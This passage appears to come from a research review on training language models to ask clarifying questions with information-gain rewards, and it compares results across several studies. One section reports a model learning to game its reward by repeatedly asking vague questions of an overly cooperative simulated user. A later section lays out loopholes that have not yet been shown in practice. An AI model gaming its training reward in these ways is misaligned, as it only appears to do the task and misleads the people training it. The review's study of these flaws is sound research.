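| Same limit, with a check of earlier answers | 43.9 | 12.0 | 71.7 |

In customer service, the rule based on information gain and cost didn't reduce the burden, and the judge rated its questions lower than those asked without a limit. Part of the reason may be that many answers were already in the customer's records. A question about the user's needs can have a high expected information gain even when the assistant could look up the answer. On research tasks, the same rule did slightly better than asking without a limit, on both burden and question value. This is one version of the repair, and a better estimate of information gain might improve it. But a plain limit cut the burden by more than half, though it lowered task success by 4.7 points.

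The measure of burden seems to reflect the effort people perceive. When two conversations had the same number of questions, people who saw a difference in effort agreed with the measure 75% of the time. But the measure depends on a judge that marks each question for clarity, length and whether it asks one thing at a time. An information score corrected with this measure would also depend on that rubric, and the judge's mistakes would affect it.

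It would also need a weight for the user's attention relative to success at the task. Zhang and colleagues expect this weight to differ between users and don't claim to know it in advance, so they report the two results separately.

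## What happens when a model is trained to raise its information score?

Most of the experiments so far used an information score to pick from a handful of questions that a model would have written anyway. Training is a harder test of the score. The model writes several questions, a program scores them, and an update makes the model more likely to write the high-scoring ones. After thousands of updates, the model will have learned to write whatever raises the score, whether or not the questions are better. A score with a small flaw can work well for choosing among five sensible questions and still train a model to ask useless ones. QUEST, the study of textbook questions, had a mild version of this problem, since training with two of its three filters raised the filters' own scores but not exam results.

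### Learning from better and worse questions

Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024), in *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, had Llama 2-Chat 7B play every part in guessing games with eight candidates, both writing the questions and working out which candidates would get a "yes". The program sampled questions until one split the candidates evenly, for a gain of 1 bit, and paired it with questions that gained less than 0.8 bits. Training on 55,000 pairs made the model more likely to ask the better question in each pair and less likely to ask the worse one. A second copy of the model was trained to imitate games made up of even splits. The table shows the share of games won.

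| Test games | Untrained | Trained on pairs | Trained by imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New objects from familiar categories | 56.7% | 68.9% | 46.6% |
| Everyday things | 51.1% | 61.1% | 42.2% |
| Celebrities | 71.1% | 72.2% | 46.7% |
| 16 candidates | 44.4% | 51.1% | |
| 29 candidates | 17.2% | 31.0% | |

Imitation raised the average information gain in all three sets Mazzaccara and colleagues tested it on, but the model won fewer games. The averages cover only the games it won, though, and quick wins almost automatically have high averages. In the first row, the imitator's wins took 4.6 questions on average, compared with 7.1 before training. With 29 candidates, training on pairs raised the success rate while the average gain fell from 0.31 to 0.28 bits, but the success rates come from only 29 games, with 5 wins before training and 9 after.

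Later methods reward each question by either its expected information gain or the gain from the answer it received. The second reward is noisier because a lucky guess such as "Is it the eagle?" can score far above its expected gain. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared the two rewards in the game Twenty Questions. Training on expected gain led to more informative questions and more wins when the target was an animal, plant or country, but not when it was a celebrity.

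The trained model also seemed better at questioning a simulated patient. GPT-5 made the final choice from the trained model's notes, and accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% in dermatology and from 84.8% to 90.2% in other specialties. Neither rise is conclusive, because each group had fewer than 100 cases.

### Moving a model towards the user's goal

Customer-service agents have no list of candidates. In June 2026, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used the text of the user's true goal instead. They worked with τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline tasks. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, follows an agent's work and may ask the user a question after each tool call. The reward is how much the exchange raises the small model's average log probability for each of the $L$ tokens in the goal:

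$$R = \frac{1}{L}\log p(\text{goal} \mid \text{history, question, reply}) - \frac{1}{L}\log p(\text{goal} \mid \text{history})$$

This is a realised gain measured against the truth, and staying silent scores zero. In one example, a user wants to exchange black trainers for grey leather ones and pay with a gift card. Asking whether the user still wants the exchange scores −0.05, because the reply adds nothing. Asking how the user wants to pay scores 0.65, because the reply gives the gift card's number and makes a typical token of the goal about 1.9 times as likely.

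The table gives the share of tasks that the agent, Qwen3-8B, completed. All the training used retail tasks.

| Reward for the question-asker | Retail | Airline | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| No training | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| An LLM judge's grades | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Likelihood of the goal after the reply | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| Information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

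The judge's grades worked as well as information gain on retail tasks and much worse on airline tasks. This is one of the few direct comparisons between the two, but the 7-point airline gap between the last two rows is a reason for caution. Training compares only questions proposed at the same point in a conversation, and the goal's likelihood before the question is the same for all of them, so subtracting it shouldn't change which questions the training favours. The gap may therefore come from how the two versions scored staying silent, or from chance differences between training runs. If chance can produce a gap that large, it could also explain much of the judge's poor result, especially with only 50 airline tasks.

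The benefit over asking nothing is better supported. With five different agents, the trained question-asker raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%. When another group reran the method in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), success was 22.9% with questions and 17.4% without.

They also found that 89.1% of the missing information in τ-bench concerned records, rules and other facts that the agent should check for itself. Their agent, PROUR, therefore samples several readings of the user's goal and predicts the next action under each. If the readings lead to different actions, it asks the user. If the action is uncertain even when the goal is fixed, it checks the records. Training rewards questions to the user for making the true goal more likely, and checks for making the correct next action more likely. PROUR completed 28.2% of tasks, compared with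 22.5% when an untrained model of the same size wrote the questions.

### Changing what the agent does next

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an information score that measures how the user's reply affects the agent's own next action, without reference to the truth. It computes the probability of that action twice, once with the reply and once with "No information found" in its place. If the user says "Friday" and the agent then searches for Friday flights, the agent's question scores well. InfoPO adds this score to a reward for completing the task, and gives the score more weight when all the attempts at a task did about equally well. The table shows averages over 13 measures of task performance.

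| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Information score only | 0.312 | 0.319 |
| Best rival training method | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| Information and task results, fixed weights | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| Information and task results, adjusted weights | 0.455 | 0.481 |

Training on the information score alone helped one model slightly and made the other slightly worse. The score was useful when combined with task results, probably because attempts that all failed could still receive different scores.

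Kong and colleagues prove that an agent needs a minimum amount of this information to succeed. With eight equally likely goals, it needs at least 2.25 bits in total to be right 90% of the time. But an agent can have the information and still fail. If it asks whether the user wants Thai or Italian food and always books the one the user didn't choose, it gains a full bit from the reply and is always wrong.

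### Bringing several models into agreement

*CLAIM*, from August 2026, uses information gain to choose training examples rather than as a reward. For each unclear request, DeepSeek-V3 writes three questions and a made-up user reply to each. Llama 3.1 8B then learns to ask the question that most reduced the entropy over the grouped answers of five models. A later training stage rewards it for matching the chosen examples.

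Without this selection, the trained model targeted the right missing detail less often on all three benchmarks (43%, 51% and 45% instead of 55%, 72% and 62%). Its decisions about whether to ask were only 2 to 5 points less accurate. A language model judged the targeting by comparing each question with a reference question, so the result doesn't show that users got better answers. The entropy score is also coarse, since five answers can produce only seven different entropies, so two questions can easily tie.

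*CLAIM* also checked a GPT-5 judge against people. The judge, three experts and a group of general users each compared the trained model's outputs with those of other models, on 100 sampled cases per rival. The judge and both groups of people favoured the trained model over most rivals, especially small models and reasoning models. There were more ties against larger models. These results are totals for each rival, so they don't show how often the judge and the people agreed about the same pair of outputs. The people also didn't have to answer the questions themselves.

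### Recovering the missing fact

CIGAsk, the method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (September 2026), rewards a question when the user's reply makes a frozen copy of the model more likely to give the correct answer. It also rewards the quality of the final answer, rewards asking when the request is ambiguous, and penalizes asking when the request is clear. The table shows the 7B model's results on questions about financial tables when it was trained without some of these parts. Answer quality is the overlap in wording with the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

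| Training reward | Answer quality | Quality after asking | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | 26% |
| Without the information term | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76% | 17% |
| Without the ambiguity bonus | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17% | 4% |
| Without either | 0.683 | 0.657 | 9% | 4% |

Removing the information term made the 7B model ask somewhat less often, but it distinguished ambiguous requests from clear ones almost as well as before. Its questions led to worse answers. The 3B model asked about as often without the term, but the quality of answers after a question fell to nearly zero. A smaller model may need more help to work out which question led to a good result. Each version was trained only once, so the smaller gaps at 7B are uncertain.

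### What models have learned to exploit

The clearest case of gaming comes from early experiments by Deng and colleagues. Their first simulated user was so cooperative that it revealed the next part of its goal when asked "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The model learned to ask vague questions like this repeatedly. They earned high scores because the replies did reveal the goal, so the fault lay in the simulator, not the formula. But vague questions failed on harder tasks that needed precise ones. Deng and colleagues then trained with a stricter simulator, which answers vague questions with replies such as "No, that's all."

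Many simulators reveal too much. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found that one of them, UserLM-8b, gave nearly twice as many ID-like details per turn as people do. A strict simulator can reveal too little, because real people sometimes give long and useful replies to open questions. Pranav M R and colleagues also trained an assistant with a simulated user that might stop answering at any point, hoping the assistant would learn to ask its most valuable questions first.

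Another problem is that good questions lose their reward when the simulated user answers them wrongly. When Qwen2.5-3B played the user for CIGAsk, only one of eight replies checked by hand matched the user's intended meaning, and answer quality fell from 0.795 to 0.677. With Qwen2.5-7B as the user, all eight replies matched and quality was 0.783.

Kong and colleagues looked for vague questions among the tenth of turns with the highest information scores and found that 59% of these turns were targeted questions and 12% were generic open ones. When they kept the weight on information fixed instead of lowering it as task results became more useful, generic questions became much more common and conversations grew longer.

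Letting a model score its own questions can also do harm, though not necessarily because the model games the score. When the model in training replaced CIGAsk's frozen copy, answer quality fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests. Its average reward rose only from 0.47 to 0.53 during training, whereas it should have kept climbing if the model had learned to game the score. Deng and colleagues also used the model in training as the scorer, and their method still worked. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) trains a model on the game twenty questions and has a separate frozen model give the answers, so the questioner's training can't change them.

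### Loopholes that nobody has demonstrated

A model might learn to ask questions that make it confident without making it right. Suppose two goals are equally likely, and the assistant misreads a reply and becomes 99% sure of the wrong one. The entropy of its belief falls by 0.92 bits, out of a possible 1. *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (2025) rewards the change in the agent's own belief about the user's intentions, which would also be 0.92 bits here. A reward based on the change in the true goal's log probability would be −5.6 bits.

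Something similar has happened in training on reasoning problems. *Know When to Explore* (2025) found in early experiments that models exploited a reward for certainty. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review, warns that such rewards can lead to overconfidence and worse reasoning. For clarifying questions, the closest evidence is InfoPO's poor results with the information reward alone, but they don't show that the model became confidently wrong.

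Comparing beliefs with the truth closes this loophole, but it requires a known goal or answer, which real users don't supply. It can also leave smaller loopholes. CIGAsk limits each question's score to between −0.5 and 2, so a question that earned the maximum a quarter of the time and badly misled the model the rest of the time would still average above zero. The separate reward for the final answer should discourage such questions. In Deng and colleagues' example, the goal's text includes the user's name and postcode, so a question could earn a reward by asking for details that the agent could look up. Their prompt forbids this, but the reward doesn't penalise it.

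InfoPO's stand-in for a missing reply could be another weak point. Suppose an agent takes the same action 90% of the time whatever the user says, but 10% of the time after the stand-in, "No information found". The user's reply doesn't affect its choice, so the true information gain is zero, but InfoPO's score would average about 2.5 bits if the action were a single token.
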